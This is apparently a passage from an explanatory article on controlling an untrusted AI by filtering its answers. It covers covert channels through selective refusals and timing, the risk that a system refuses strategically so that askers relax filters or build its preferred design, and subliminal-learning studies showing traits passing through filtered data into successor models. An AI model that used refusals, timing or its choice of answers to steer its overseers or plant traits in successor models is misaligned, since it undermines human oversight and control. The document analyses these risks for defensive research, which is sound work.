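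Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if someone has optimized it for a hostile purpose, and that highly optimized answers are rare. Gwern objects that there are vastly more ways to build an insecure computer system than a secure one, so a hostile system can do harm without designing a trap, just by leaving out a precaution that nobody asked for. Another commenter compares this to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

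Fischer replied that ordinary security flaws are easier to deal with, because people have to defend only against other people and accidents, not a superintelligence. For example, they could keep the computer that runs the system off the internet. Gwern answered that people had connected their AI systems to the internet anyway.

They are partly talking about different dangers. A backdoor that depends on an obscure compiler bug is probably very rare among valid programs, so the filter should remove it. But if one program in ten has an ordinary exploitable flaw, a filter that leaves 1,000 programs leaves about 100 with such a flaw. In that case, a stronger specification, such as one requiring memory safety, would help more than a stronger filter. Fischer also accepts that the method does not suit goals so ambitious that a large share of acceptable plans would involve something dangerous, such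 as letting the system out of its box.

### Refusal and timing

Even if only one answer can pass, the answerer can refuse to give it. Over 1,000 questions, an answerer that freely chooses which to refuse can convey 1,000 bits. Halberstadt's rule of shutting the system down if it gives up more than 1% of the time would allow at most ten refusals, but the choice of which questions to refuse could still convey about 78 bits.

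A refusal conveys only one bit, but it can still change what people do. If a system withholds the proof that one design is safe, engineers may build another design that the system prefers. The random filter is especially vulnerable because an asker who gets no answer may conclude that the filter is too strict and relax it from passing one answer in a million to one in a thousand. On average, one dangerous answer then survives, and the system can submit it. Drawing a new filter of the same strength after every refusal isn't safe either. If each filter has a 0.1% chance of letting a dangerous answer through, a system that keeps refusing until one does would need to wait for about 1,000 filters.

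Fischer suggests comparing several systems, which would expose one that withholds answers the others give. But capable systems might all recognize which questions to refuse without communicating. The asker could instead commit in advance to what to ask after each possible reply, so that a refusal can't lead to an unplanned question. Fischer concedes that this could be a severe handicap, because the asker would need a complete strategy before learning anything from the system.

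Timing is easier to control. If an answer can arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable seconds, its timing carries 10 bits. The asker can set a deadline, treat anything later as a refusal, and release every result at the deadline, but easy questions then take as long as hard ones.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Removing answers with suspicious content is another possible safeguard, but experiments with language models show that it can fail. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from its replies, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. This "student" also came to prefer owls, an effect they named subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs with computer code and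 written reasoning.

The filter left a lot of choice. Even a filter that accepted only lists of eight numbers from 0 to 999 would allow 10²⁴ different replies, or about 80 bits per reply.

Blank and colleagues found that telling the first model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training the student on the first model's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed this shift from the first model before it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Unrelated models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the trait usually doesn't pass between them.

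The trait can outlast many rounds of filtering. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of models, each a fresh copy of the same base model that learned only from the previous generation's numbers. When asked to choose an animal, the original owl-loving models always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three chains because more of the first model's replies passed the filter, so other chains might preserve the trait less well. When they removed the model's usual background instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the preference. A test of behaviour can therefore miss a trait that reappears under other conditions.

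But subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%. They saw no effect when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, though this may depend on the training settings and the amount of data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

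People can sometimes recover the hidden trait from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the instructions that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of numbers (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026). In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instructions named the right animal. The method requires access to the model, and it was less reliable when the researchers planted the trait by directly altering the model's internal activity.

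A judge model can pass a trait to a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write invented words or numbers, which a judge that favored one animal then scored. The student received only the scores. In 17 of 46 usable setups, its preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. Compared with training under a judge that favored a different animal, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names changed by about 5% in one setup and 18% in another. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

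None of this shows that a system would choose its answers to influence anyone. The owl-loving model was only following an instruction about owls, and the trait appeared in its numbers as a side effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* comes closer to deliberate choice, because its researchers selected existing examples from ordinary datasets. Models trained on those examples took on a chosen persona, or replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The same selection worked on models with different architectures. An answerer that could choose among acceptable answers with similar skill might influence models in the same way, but here the researchers made the selection, using a method designed for the purpose.

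In all these experiments, the receiver was a model in training, usually on thousands of examples. The results are weak evidence about an engineer who reads one certified design or runs one verified program. They are more relevant to a company that trains its next model on proofs written by an untrusted model. A checker can confirm that every proof is valid, but the untrusted model's choice of proofs might still pass a trait to the new model. Accepting only canonical proofs would remove that choice, though the untrusted model could still shape the training data by withholding proofs of some theorems.
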